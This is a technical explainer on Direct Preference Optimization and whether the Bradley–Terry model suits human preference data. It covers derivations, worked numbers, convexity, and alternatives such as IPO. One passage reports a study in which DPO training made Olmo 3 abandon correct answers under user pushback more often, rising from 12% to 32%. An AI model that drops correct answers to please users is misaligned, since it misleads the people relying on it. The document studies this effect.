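The partition function cancels because Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between the rewards. It wouldn't cancel if judges were, say, more decisive about two good answers than about two bad ones with the same difference in reward. It also wouldn't cancel if A and B answered different prompts, since each prompt has its own Z.

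The last step is maximum likelihood. Nobody knows π*, so the policy in training, π, takes its place. If A is the preferred response and B the rejected one, the loss for the pair is

loss = −log σ( β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B)) )

This is the loss of an ordinary reward model, with the implicit reward replacing the reward network's output. The expression inside the sigmoid is the margin, and computing it requires only the probabilities of the two responses under the two models.

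Rafailov and colleagues also give a version for rankings, based on the Plackett–Luce model. The probability of a ranking is a product of fractions, one for each place. Substituting the expression for the reward puts the same factor, e^(β log Z), in the numerator and denominator of each fraction, so it cancels. In the colour example, the ranking yellow, blue, red has a probability of about 19%, whether computed from rewards or from implicit rewards. With two responses, this version is the same as ordinary DPO.

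### The loss in numbers

Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference policy. Every margin is then 0, every predicted preference is 50%, and the loss for every pair is log 2, or about 0.69.

Suppose training raises the preferred response to 1.5 times its reference probability and lowers the rejected response to 0.5 times its own. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (log 1.5 − log 0.5), or 0.11. The predicted preference is σ(0.11), or 52.7%, and the loss is 0.64. The ratio between the two probabilities has tripled, but the predicted preference has risen only 2.7 percentage points from its starting value of 50%.

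In the DPO loss, the odds that judges prefer A to B equal the factor by which training has changed the ratio of A's probability to B's, raised to the power β. With β = 0.1, tripling the ratio gives odds of 3^0.1, or about 1.12. A prediction of 80% requires odds of 4, so the ratio has to grow by a factor of 4^10, or about a million. The table shows how the required factor depends on β.

| β | Prediction after the ratio triples | Loss | Change in ratio for a prediction of 80% |
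|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.7% | 0.64 | 1,048,576 |
| 0.5 | 63.4% | 0.46 | 16 |
| 1 | 75.0% | 0.29 | 4 |

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries of Reddit posts. A smaller β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the policy must move further to express the same preference.

A millionfold change in the ratio of the two responses' probabilities can come from small changes to each token, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If both responses have 100 tokens, the ratio changes this much when each token of the preferred response becomes 7.2% more probable and each token of the rejected one becomes 6.7% less probable.

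The predicted preference also differs from the chance that the policy will produce A rather than B. If the reference policy was a million times more likely to produce B, a millionfold increase in the ratio of A's probability to B's only makes the two about equally likely. Because the loss depends only on how much this ratio has changed from the reference, it can fall while both responses become less probable. If A falls to 0.6 times its reference probability and B to 0.2 times, the ratio triples and the loss is again 0.64.

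### What the gradient does

The gradient shows how each pair changes the network's weights. The slope of −log σ(margin) with respect to the margin is −σ(−margin). The reference policy is fixed, so only the policy's own probabilities contribute to the gradient of the margin. Together these give

gradient of the loss = −β × σ(−margin) × (gradient of log π(A) − gradient of log π(B))

Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, which makes A more probable relative to B. The size of the step depends on the weight σ(−margin), which is the probability that the implicit rewards currently give to the wrong answer, B beating A. It is 0.5 at the start of training. By the time the prediction for A reaches 80%, it has dropped to 0.2. If the implicit rewards instead favour B with 80% confidence, the weight is 0.8, so pairs in the wrong order have the most influence. (An appendix to the DPO paper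 prints this weight with the two responses swapped, but the formula in the main text is correct.)

Without the weight, the loss would be −log π(A) + log π(B). This has no lower limit, since training can always reduce it by making B less probable. Rafailov and colleagues used a loss of this kind to train a model to summarize Reddit posts, and its summaries degenerated into long repetitions of the word "when".

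The weight in DPO shrinks as the margin grows, but it never reaches 0. If a pair has only one label, a larger margin always gives a lower loss. With several judges, the labels balance each other. Suppose 80% of them prefer A. The average push towards A is proportional to

0.8 × σ(−margin) − 0.2 × σ(margin) = 0.8 − σ(margin)

which is 0 when the predicted preference is exactly 80%. A loss whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probability is the true one is called a proper loss. The negative logarithm of the predicted probability has this property whether or not Bradley–Terry is true. Bradley–Terry matters when one set of scores has to fit several overlapping pairs.

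### Which step needs which assumption

The derivation combines several assumptions, and only some of them have anything to do with how people choose.

| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Find the best policy | The policy can be any distribution, β is positive, and every response has a positive reference probability |
| Write the reward as a log-ratio | The penalty is the KL divergence |
| Cancel the partition function | Preferences depend only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt |
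| Use the sigmoid | Bradley–Terry |
| Minimise the negative log-likelihood | The labels are independent draws from the preference probabilities |

In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) changed the second of these assumptions. They considered penalties that average a convex function f of the ratio u = π(y)/π_ref(y) over the reference policy's responses. The KL divergence in RLHF is the case f(u) = u log u. Under certain conditions, the reward is β times the slope of f at u, plus a constant that cancels as before. The table compares three penalties, again with β = 0.1, and with u = 1.5 for A and u = 0.5 for B.

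| Penalty | Implicit reward | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, as in RLHF | β log u | 0.110 |
| Forward KL divergence, which swaps the two policies | −β/u | 0.133 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | β log(2u/(1 + u)) | 0.059 |

All three losses use the same Bradley–Terry sigmoid, so the log-ratio in DPO is not evidence of anything about human choice.

The method doesn't work for every penalty. The chi-squared penalty uses f(u) = (u − 1)², whose slope stays finite as u approaches 0, so the best policy may give a poor response a probability of exactly 0. That probability would still be 0 if the response's reward were even lower, so we can't recover the reward from the policy. The KL penalty avoids this because the slope of u log u goes to minus infinity as u approaches 0, which keeps every probability above 0.

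The sigmoid can also be replaced. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the partition function still cancels if the preference probability is any strictly increasing function of the difference in utility (the margin). For example, Thurstone's Case V would replace the sigmoid with the cumulative normal curve, and Christiano and colleagues' adjustment for random answers would give 0.05 + 0.9 × σ(margin). The Rao–Kupper loss that Chen and colleagues used for ties also meets this condition, because its win probability is a sigmoid of the margin minus a constant.

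Rescaling the curve is equivalent to changing β. For example, σ(margin/2) with β = 0.2 is the same as σ(margin) with β = 0.1. The best β therefore depends partly on how noisy the judges are.

### Theorem 1 and the match with RLHF

A reward network can assign any numbers to responses, while an implicit reward must have the form β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where the probabilities π(y) add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that this form can still express every set of Bradley–Terry preferences.

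They call two reward functions equivalent if, for each prompt, they differ by the same amount on every response. Rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 for the three colours are equivalent to rewards of 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The extra 5 doesn't change the preference probabilities. It doesn't change the best policy either, because it multiplies each product and Z by the same number. All the rewards that are equivalent to one another form an equivalence class.

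According to the theorem, every class contains a reward that is an implicit reward for some policy, provided that β and all the reference probabilities are positive. Subtracting β log Z from any reward in the class proves this, because it leaves β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)), which is the implicit reward for π*. For the colours, the resulting rewards are −0.103, −0.003 and 0.097.

There is only one such reward in each class. If two implicit rewards differed by a constant c, the probabilities in one policy would all be e^(c/β) times those in the other. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so c must be 0. DPO therefore doesn't require choosing a zero point for the rewards, as Ouyang and colleagues had to do for theirs.

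The theorem shows that writing the reward in terms of a policy loses no generality, as long as the policy is tabular. It isn't evidence that human preferences follow Bradley–Terry, because it assumes a reward function and doesn't use preference data.

Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as optimising the same objective as RLHF. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that this holds even if Bradley–Terry is false. For any reward, the loss of the reward model equals the DPO loss of the policy that is best for that reward. If some policy had a lower DPO loss than the one RLHF finds, its implicit reward would also have a lower reward-model loss, which is impossible if the reward model was already the best fit. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, extend the result to other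 losses that depend on the reward difference, as long as both methods use the same loss.

So when Bradley–Terry is false, RLHF and DPO make the same mistake. In the earlier example, judges preferred A to C only 60% of the time, so no Bradley–Terry scores fitted exactly. With β = 1 and a reference policy that assigns each response a probability of one third, both methods would give A about 54%, B 26% and C 20%. The only sign of the poor fit would be a higher loss.

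The two methods match only under certain conditions. Azar and colleagues assume that the reward-model loss has a minimum. It has none if every judge prefers A to B, because a larger reward difference always fits better. They also point out, for a related loss, that the optimum isn't unique when the data leave out some responses, and the same is true of DPO. Suppose the reference policy is uniform over A, B and C, β is 1, judges prefer A to B 80% of the time, and nobody ever compares C with anything. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10 has the same DPO loss as one that gives them 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90, because the data determine only the ratio of A to B, which is 4 in both.

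For DPO to match RLHF in a real network, some setting of the weights must also produce the right policy. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO finds the RLHF policy if the true reward is an implicit reward for some setting of the weights, but is not guaranteed to otherwise.

### In what sense the loss is convex

The logistic loss is convex in the margin. Whether it is also convex in the trained parameters depends on how those parameters determine the margin.

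The simplest case is a tabular policy with a free number, or logit, for each response. The probability of response y is e^(logit of y) divided by the sum of e^(logit) over all responses. In the ratio between two responses this sum cancels, so log π(A) − log π(B) is just the logit of A minus the logit of B, and

margin = β × (logit of A − logit of B − log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)))

The last term is a constant, so the margin is linear in the logits. A convex function of a linear function is convex, and averaging preserves convexity, so the DPO loss over a whole dataset is convex in the logits. Azar and colleagues use this argument for a squared loss, and it also works for the logistic loss. Any local minimum is therefore a global minimum, so training can't get stuck at a worse one. If the comparisons link all the responses and a minimum exists, only one policy attains it.

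Even for a tabular policy, the loss isn't generally convex in the probabilities themselves. With two responses, equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the loss is 0.59 when the preferred response has probability 0.9, and it approaches 0 as that probability approaches 1. A convex loss could therefore be at most 0.29 at the midpoint, 0.95, but the actual loss there is 0.56.

The DPO loss is also convex for some models with fewer parameters than responses. In a log-linear policy, each logit is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, so the margin is linear in the weights. The DPO loss is then a form of logistic regression loss, which is convex in the weights. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) uses a similar log-linear form to extend this to decisions made over many steps.

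The loss need not be convex in a neural network's weights, because the network's layers multiply weights together. Suppose a network has two weights, the difference between the logits of A and B is their product, the reference policy gives A and B equal probabilities, and β is 1. If both weights are 2, or both are −2, the margin is 4 and the loss is 0.02. Halfway between these points, both weights are 0, the margin is 0, and the loss is 0.69, whereas a convex function could be no higher than 0.02 there.

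Language models also have logits for individual tokens, which differ from logits for whole responses. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) argues that convexity in the token logits helps explain why supervised fine-tuning is more stable than PPO. It proves that the supervised loss has this property at each token and that PPO's loss doesn't.

DPO's loss isn't convex in general either. Suppose β is 1 and every token in both responses has its reference probability, except one near the end of the rejected response whose reference probability is 0.5. If that token's probability is σ(t), where t is its logit minus the logit of the only alternative, the loss is log(1 + 2σ(t)). This rises from 0.69 at t = 0 to 1.09 at t = 4, but only to 1.10 at t = 8. A convex function that rose by 0.39 over the first half of this interval would rise by at least as much over the second half.

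The dispute about whether preference optimisation needs a convex loss is therefore about the curve that turns a margin into a loss, and neither side claims that the loss is convex in a language model's weights. Tang and colleagues define a family of methods, including DPO, that apply a convex function to the margin. One of their examples, the Savage loss, is σ(−margin)², which isn't convex. It equals 0.96 at a margin of −4, 0.78 at −2 and 0.25 at 0, but a convex function with the same values at −4 and 0 could be no higher than 0.61 at −2. Zhou and colleagues argue that the curve doesn't have to be convex, as long as the loss always falls when the margin grows.

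## The case that Bradley–Terry is a sound working assumption

The case for Bradley–Terry is that fitting it gives the right preference probabilities when the model is true and a well-defined approximation when it is false, and that developers can collect comparisons in a way that makes it true. Few researchers would claim that human judgments follow the model exactly.

### What the fit recovers

Take one pair of responses with a true preference probability of p, and suppose the model predicts q. The expected logistic loss is

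−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = entropy of p + KL divergence of p from q

The entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), reflects how much the judges disagree, and no model can reduce it. If p is 0.8, the entropy is 0.500. Predicting 0.7 gives a loss of 0.526, and the extra 0.026 is the KL divergence.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the loss over a whole dataset splits in the same way:

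expected loss = constant + average KL divergence of the true preference probabilities from the predicted ones

The loss weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. So if some scores in the fitted family reproduce all the true probabilities, minimising the loss recovers those probabilities for every pair that judges compare. Rafailov and colleagues rely on a guarantee of this kind when they note that DPO inherits the statistical consistency of Bradley–Terry.

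The guarantee applies to the exact minimum with unlimited data. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, show that a model whose loss is only close to the minimum may still rank responses incorrectly. Suppose that a network can separate the scores of two near-synonyms by at most 0.01, and that every judge prefers the first. The lowest possible loss is then 0.688. Giving both the same score raises the loss only slightly, to 0.693, but fails to rank them. Mohri and Zhong prove that, for families of score functions with this limitation, a low logistic loss does not give a general bound on ranking errors. However, the ranking errors used in their proof involve pairs whose scores the network can barely separate, and confusing two near-synonyms usually does little harm.

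### The closest fit when the model is false

If no scores reproduce the true probabilities, the same formula shows that training finds the Bradley–Terry model with the lowest average KL divergence, among those whose scores the network can represent. This is similar to fitting a straight line to slightly curved data.

One objection is that the closest fit depends on which pairs the developer collected. The table shows the best fit for each of two datasets drawn from the same judges, using the earlier example of three preferences that no scores can fit.

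| Pair | True preference | Fit with equal numbers of comparisons | Fit with a tenth as many comparisons of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 67% | 76% |
| B over C | 70% | 57% | 35% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% | 64% |

In the second dataset, the fit ranks C above B, although 70% of judges prefer B to C. The many comparisons with A outweigh the few between B and C. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the change lowers the probability DPO assigns to B from 26% to 16%.

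Defenders of Bradley–Terry argue that developers can test it by refitting the model with different weights on the pairs. If the model is true, the same scores fit every pair, so the weights don't matter. If the scores change by more than chance would explain, the model is wrong in a way that affects the result.

Developers can also choose how much weight each pair of responses gets in the fit. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that when all pairs count equally, the fit matches each response's average win rate, apart from a correction for the paper's penalty on large scores. In the first dataset above, the average win rates are 70% for A, 45% for B and 35% for C, and the fitted probabilities give the same averages. So even when Bradley–Terry is false, a higher score means a higher average win rate against the other responses in the data.

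Near-duplicates distort this average. Suppose the dataset contains seven nearly identical versions of C. With every pair counted equally, A's win rates against its eight rivals add up to 0.8 + 7 × 0.6 = 5.0, and B's add up to 0.2 + 7 × 0.7 = 5.1. The fit now ranks B above A, although 80% of judges prefer A to B. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others, and prove that near-duplicates then have little effect on the scores. When they tested this on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the annotators, adding near-duplicates changed the ordinary fit much more than the weighted one. Their method requires someone to choose a measure of similarity.

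A third answer is that some of the problem comes from the data. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover a population's average rewards from comparisons, even with unlimited data and only two annotators and two responses. Some methods still do better than others. Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, finds that when users differ, RLHF and DPO can fall arbitrarily far short of the best achievable average satisfaction, depending on how developers sample the pairs. A rival method keeps the shortfall within a fixed bound however they sample them. The dependence on sampling is therefore a drawback of fitting one score, and careful data collection can only reduce it.

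### Which comparisons teach the most

Pukdee and colleagues find that if Bradley–Terry holds, the amount of data a developer needs depends partly on the true margin, the real difference between two responses' scores. An estimate of the margin that is off by 1 still puts the responses in the right order if the true margin is 2, but it can reverse them if the true margin is 0.5.

The other property is connectivity, which measures how much we can learn about the rest from the compared pairs. For any two candidate score functions, we can divide how much their score differences disagree on the compared pairs by how much the functions disagree on the responses used for testing. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio for any two candidates. If judges compare only A with B and C with D, connectivity is 0, because adding 10 to the scores of both C and D doesn't change the predictions for either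 comparison.

Suppose instead that judges compare four responses in a chain, A with B, B with C and C with D. If each response has its own free score, connectivity is 0.78. It rises to 2.67 if they spread the same number of comparisons evenly over all six pairs. The bound on the average squared error is inversely proportional to connectivity, so the chain makes it about 3.4 times as large, other things being equal. For the share of test pairs in the right order, Pukdee and colleagues prove that

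accuracy ≥ share of pairs with a true margin of at least k − C / (k² × connectivity)

for any positive k, where C shrinks as the data grow.

In a test on 16 artificial items with known scores, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Connectivity fell when the rejected responses were either very easy or very hard to beat. Choosing the rejected responses to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large. With real preferences, nobody knows the true scores, so developers can't measure the margins directly.

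### Comparisons that follow the model by construction

Some preference datasets, like the one for Instella-MoE, pair a strong model's response with a weak model's. Pukdee and colleagues prove that such pairs follow Bradley–Terry exactly if, for each prompt, the two models' responses are sampled independently.

Let p₊ be the probability that the good source gives a response, and p₋ the probability that the bad source gives it. A pair with A preferred to B occurs with probability p₊(A) × p₋(B), and the reverse pair with probability p₊(B) × p₋(A). Among all comparisons of A and B, the odds that A is the preferred one are therefore

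[p₊(A) × p₋(B)] / [p₊(B) × p₋(A)] = [p₊(A)/p₋(A)] / [p₊(B)/p₋(B)]

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with p₊/p₋ as the worth of each response. The score is the logarithm of this ratio, called the log density ratio.

| Response | Good source | Bad source | Worth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.61 |

A is preferred to B in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of all pairs, and B to A in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. A therefore wins 75% of their comparisons, which equals 3/(3 + 1). B beats C in 15% of pairs and loses in 3%, for a win rate of 83.3%. A beats C in 30% and loses in 2%, for a win rate of 93.75%. The log-odds are 1.10, 1.61 and 2.71, and the first two add up to the third, as Bradley–Terry requires. The remaining 26% of pairs contain the same response twice and don't affect the fit.

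Conversely, any Bradley–Terry scores can come from a pair of independent good and bad sources. If we multiply the probabilities of any bad source that can produce every response by e^score, and rescale them to add up to 1, we get a good source that, paired with the bad one, produces those scores up to an added constant. No two independent sources could produce the preferences of 80%, 70% and 60% in the earlier example.

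DPO's best policy for such data is proportional to π_ref × (p₊/p₋)^(1/β). With β = 1, this equals the good source when the reference policy is the bad source. When the reference policy is already the good source, DPO goes further and gives A, B and C probabilities of 85%, 14% and 1%. So a model trained on such pairs should be able to surpass the source of its preferred responses.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) observed something similar in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took a model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per response and trained it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two. The model then averaged 81.1 headings per response. Supervised fine-tuning on the three-heading responses reduced the average to 4.4.

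They also used this approach to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO. The preferred responses came from a 3-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with no judge to compare them. The trained model matched Tülu 3, an open model trained from the same starting point, on 11 benchmarks. Tülu 3's developers had used much stronger models to write responses and GPT-4o to grade them. *Olmo 3* reports that further fine-tuning on a strong model's reasoning made its model worse, whereas pairing the same reasoning with worse responses gave DPO a useful signal.

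However, when the preferred and rejected responses come from different sources, the score measures how much more likely one source is than the other to produce a response, which isn't the same as quality. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. In almost half of its DPO data, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. After DPO, Olmo 3 did this 32% of the time, up from 12%, although the researchers found no examples of the behaviour in the data.

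When Blank and colleagues trained on the pairs from these two sources alone, the rate was 35%. When they swapped the preferred and rejected responses, it fell to 0.6%. They also trained 15 models on pairs from various sources, and the log ratio of the two sources' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates, roughly as the log density ratio predicts. Bradley–Terry can therefore describe the data perfectly even when the model trained on that data learns something nobody wanted.

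The theorem also doesn't cover every dataset built from a strong and a weak model. Geng and colleagues sometimes used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so each model gives only one response to a prompt. The preferred response then always wins, and no finite Bradley–Terry scores fit the data. Independence also generally fails when a judge reads both responses before choosing, as human labelers do, so for those data Bradley–Terry remains an assumption about the judges.

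### Learning from one comparison per response

Bradley–Terry was designed for a few items that judges compare many times. Sun and colleagues point out that public chatbot rankings still work this way, with 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. But in a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response takes on the order of N log N comparisons. For 200,000 responses, that is about 2.4 million, ignoring constant factors, while the dataset has only 100,000.

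Predicting scores from features of the text makes it possible to estimate them even if no response appears in more than one comparison. Suppose a response gains a fixed number of points for answering the question and loses a fixed number for each factual error. Only those two numbers have to be learned, and every comparison helps to estimate them. A reward model predicts scores in this way, using features from a language model.

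Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can learn the true preference probabilities from such data. They assume that:

- preferences follow Bradley–Terry, and the reward depends on the prompt and response only through a known embedding, a list of d numbers that represents the text
- the reward is a smooth function of the embedding
- near-certain preferences are rare in the data
- most of the network's weights are 0, none is larger than 1 in size, and the network grows with the data at a suitable rate
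- training gets close to the lowest possible loss.

Their measure of error is the KL divergence with a cap on the log-ratio, so that a few extreme mistakes can't make it infinite. With n comparisons, this error is at most a constant times

n^(−(1 + α)s / ((1 + α)s + d)) × network depth × (log n)²

where s measures the smoothness of the reward, and α, between 0 and 1, is higher when near-certain preferences are rarer. The bound approaches 0 as n grows, so the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. Differences in reward converge too, over most of the embedding space.

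The convergence may be extremely slow. With s = 2, α = 1 and an embedding of 10 numbers, halving the first factor takes about 11 times as much data. With 1,000 numbers, it takes about 10^75 times as much, and language models often use larger embeddings. The theorem shows that learning from single comparisons is possible in principle, but it can't explain why reward models work with the datasets developers have. Presumably the reward depends on far fewer than 1,000 features. The proof covers only reward models with a fixed embedding, so it doesn't apply to DPO, which trains the whole language model.

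The bound on reward differences gets worse as preferences approach certainty, so Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses of similar quality. This is compatible with Pukdee and colleagues' result that large margins help, because that result concerns identifying the better response, not estimating the size of the reward difference. For example, preference probabilities of 99% and 99.9% correspond to score differences of 4.6 and 6.9. A hundred judgments would hardly distinguish the two cases, but far fewer would show which response is better.

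When data are scarce, a simple model can also predict better than a flexible one, even if the simple model's assumptions are false. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, compared rating systems on seven games and on human votes between chatbots. Bradley–Terry failed a statistical test on all eight datasets, but on six of the games, Elo or a similar system with one score per player predicted results better than the more flexible systems. In tennis, with about 50 matches per player, Elo had an average loss of 0.624, compared with 0.682 for a system that estimated each pair's win rate separately and 0.693 for guessing 50% every time. The flexible systems did better on the card game Hearthstone, where 27 competitors had played about 4,600 games each. Preference data are sparser than any of these datasets. But a network that reads both responses can share information between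 pairs without assuming a single score, so the results from games are only weak evidence for using Bradley–Terry on preference data.

### DPO's first experiments

In 2023, the best practical argument for the assumption was that DPO worked. Rafailov and colleagues used it to train GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts, using human preferences collected by Stiennon and colleagues. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's did so about 57% of the time, each at its best sampling temperature. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had seen in preference training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

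For dialogue, Rafailov et al. trained Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on 170,000 conversations from an Anthropic dataset. They couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat the base Pythia model, so they replaced PPO with a method that takes more computation, which generates 128 responses and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. DPO did about as well or better. It was also the only computationally efficient method whose responses GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own preferred ones.

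These results are weak evidence for Bradley–Terry itself, because the reward models used for PPO and for choosing among 128 responses normally assume it too. They mainly show that DPO could replace reinforcement learning at that scale.

The sentiment experiment is more informative because the true reward was known. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and used a classifier both to label the preference pairs and to measure the final reward. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence from the reference policy, even compared with versions of PPO that had access to the true reward.

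The labels in this experiment didn't follow Bradley–Terry. The response that the classifier scored as more positive always won, however small the difference, whereas Bradley–Terry implies that nearly equal responses each win about half the time. DPO worked well anyway. But a single score still determined every label, so the experiment shows that DPO can work when the assumed curve relating score differences to win probabilities is wrong. It doesn't test what happens when no single score fits the preferences.

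## The case that a single reward score distorts human preferences

Critics of Bradley–Terry make two separate arguments. The first is that the model converts preference probabilities into log-odds, which become infinite at 100%, and the KL penalty then no longer keeps the policy near the reference policy. The second is that when people disagree, their preferences may not fit any single set of scores, and a model that fits one anyway will favour some people over others.

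### A general objective for preferences

Azar and colleagues make the first argument with an objective that uses preference probabilities directly and contains no reward:

objective = average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) − β × KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy

Here y is a response from the policy, y′ is a response from the source that generated the training data, and Ψ is any function that never decreases as the probability rises. Let g(y) be the average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) over y′. This average takes the place of the reward, so the best policy has the same form as in RLHF:

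π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(g(y)/β) / Z

RLHF and DPO correspond to choosing the log-odds as Ψ. If Bradley–Terry holds, the log-odds of y over y′ are r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant that doesn't change the best policy. The general objective, RLHF and DPO then all have the same solution. If Bradley–Terry is false, the match is only approximate. For the earlier preferences of 80%, 70% and 60%, with β = 1 and all three responses equally likely at the start, the log-odds objective gives A, B and C probabilities of 55%, 25% and 20%, while DPO gives 54%, 26% and 20%.

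Near certainty, a small change in probability produces a large change in log-odds. Raising a preference probability from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. Azar and colleagues doubt that a policy should gain as much from the second change as from the first.

### When one response always wins

If every judge prefers A to B, Bradley–Terry can fit their choices only with an infinite reward difference. The best policy then gives B a probability of 0, however large the KL penalty coefficient β is, because infinity divided by β is still infinite.

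Judges rarely agree completely, but a dataset with one label per pair makes every preference look unanimous. If 80% of judges prefer A, three independent labels will include a disagreement 48% of the time, but a single label can't show any. Azar and colleagues therefore expect DPO to overfit, especially with language models, which have so many possible responses that most appear in very few comparisons.

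RLHF has the same infinite optimum in theory. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the rewards finite. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting protects RLHF. If the reward difference stops growing at 3, and A and B start out equally likely, the penalty works again, and RLHF gives A a probability of 95% at β = 1 and 57% at β = 10. DPO has no separate reward model, so it doesn't get this protection.

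### Identity preference optimisation

Azar and colleagues fix this by choosing a Ψ that can't become infinite. The simplest choice is the identity, Ψ(q) = q, which gives identity preference optimisation (IPO). Training then maximises the policy's average win rate against the responses in the data, minus the usual penalty.

Let w(y) be the average win rate of response y, and let h be the log-ratio gap between A and B:

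h = log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))

Let h be DPO's margin divided by β. Under the best policy, h = (w(A) − w(B))/β, where w(A) and w(B) are the win rates of responses A and B. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, h can't exceed 1/β.

Suppose A and B are equally common in the data and A always beats B. Half the time, A's randomly drawn opponent is another copy of A, which counts as a 50% chance of winning, and the other half it is B. A's average win rate is therefore ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75, and B's is 0.25. The gap is 0.5/β, which is finite. The table shows the probability each method gives A when the reference policy gives each response 50%.

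| β | DPO, 80% prefer A | DPO, all prefer A | IPO, 80% prefer A | IPO, all prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 100% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 57.4% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 53.5% | 100% | 50.7% | 51.2% |

The same β means different things in the two methods because DPO uses log-odds and IPO uses win rates, so the useful comparison is between the 80% and 100% columns within each method. For IPO, mistaking an 80% preference for a certain one makes little difference.

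To train a policy this way, one could penalise the squared difference between h and (w(A) − w(B))/β, but the win rates are unknown. Azar and colleagues prove that individual labels (1 if judges prefer the first response, 0 otherwise) can replace them if both responses are drawn independently from the same source. The gap h is a term for the first response minus a term for the second. When we expand the square and average, each term is multiplied only by the average label for its own response, which depends on that response's win rate. The substitution therefore changes the expected loss only by a constant.

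Each pair counts twice, once in each order. With the preferred response first, the gap is h and the target is 1/β. With the rejected response first, the gap is −h and the target is 0. The average of the two squared errors is

½(h − 1/β)² + ½h² = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²)

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, which leaves

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

Multiplying by β² turns this into (margin − 0.5)². IPO pulls the margin of every pair towards 0.5, even if the margin is already larger. If 80% of labels favour A, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.3. In general, if p is the fraction of labels favouring A, IPO's margin is p − 0.5, whereas DPO's is the log-odds of p.

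### The bandit tests and the replies

Azar and colleagues tested both losses on bandit problems, which have a few possible responses and no prompt. Each policy was a list of free logits, trained for 18,000 steps. The first dataset compared each pair of responses once. A beat both B and C, and B beat C. DPO ended up always choosing A at every β they tried. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. With a uniform reference policy, IPO's exact solution gives A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% at β = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% at β = 0.1.

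They also report that DPO gives a probability of 0 to a response that never wins, again for every β. Such responses should be common, because a response that appears only once and loses has no wins. The dataset they print for this test compares only A and B, which would leave C's logit unchanged under either loss, so it is presumably a misprint.

Another of their tests is harder to interpret. A beats B 99% of the time but wins only 25% of the time against C and D, while D beats each of the others 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, IPO chose D and DPO chose A, which the paper attributes to A's 99% win rate against B. But if all pairs are equally common, the scores that minimise DPO's loss rank the options by average win rate, which is 75% for D and about 50% for A, so the exact minimum can't favour A. DPO's choice presumably came from uneven sampling or from the training run. These toy problems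 don't show which loss trains a better language model.

Developers can stop DPO early, as Azar and colleagues acknowledge, which keeps the gap finite but weakens the connection between β and the result. For example, suppose two responses, A and B, have equal reference probabilities and a single label favors A. After 50 steps of gradient descent on their logits with a step size of 1, DPO gives B a probability of about 1.2% at β = 0.1, 0.2% at β = 0.5 and 1.0% at β = 1. The number of steps now limits how far the policy moves, and raising β doesn't reliably keep it closer to the reference policy.

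Another reply is label smoothing, which assumes that each label is wrong with some small probability ε:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(margin) − ε log σ(−margin)

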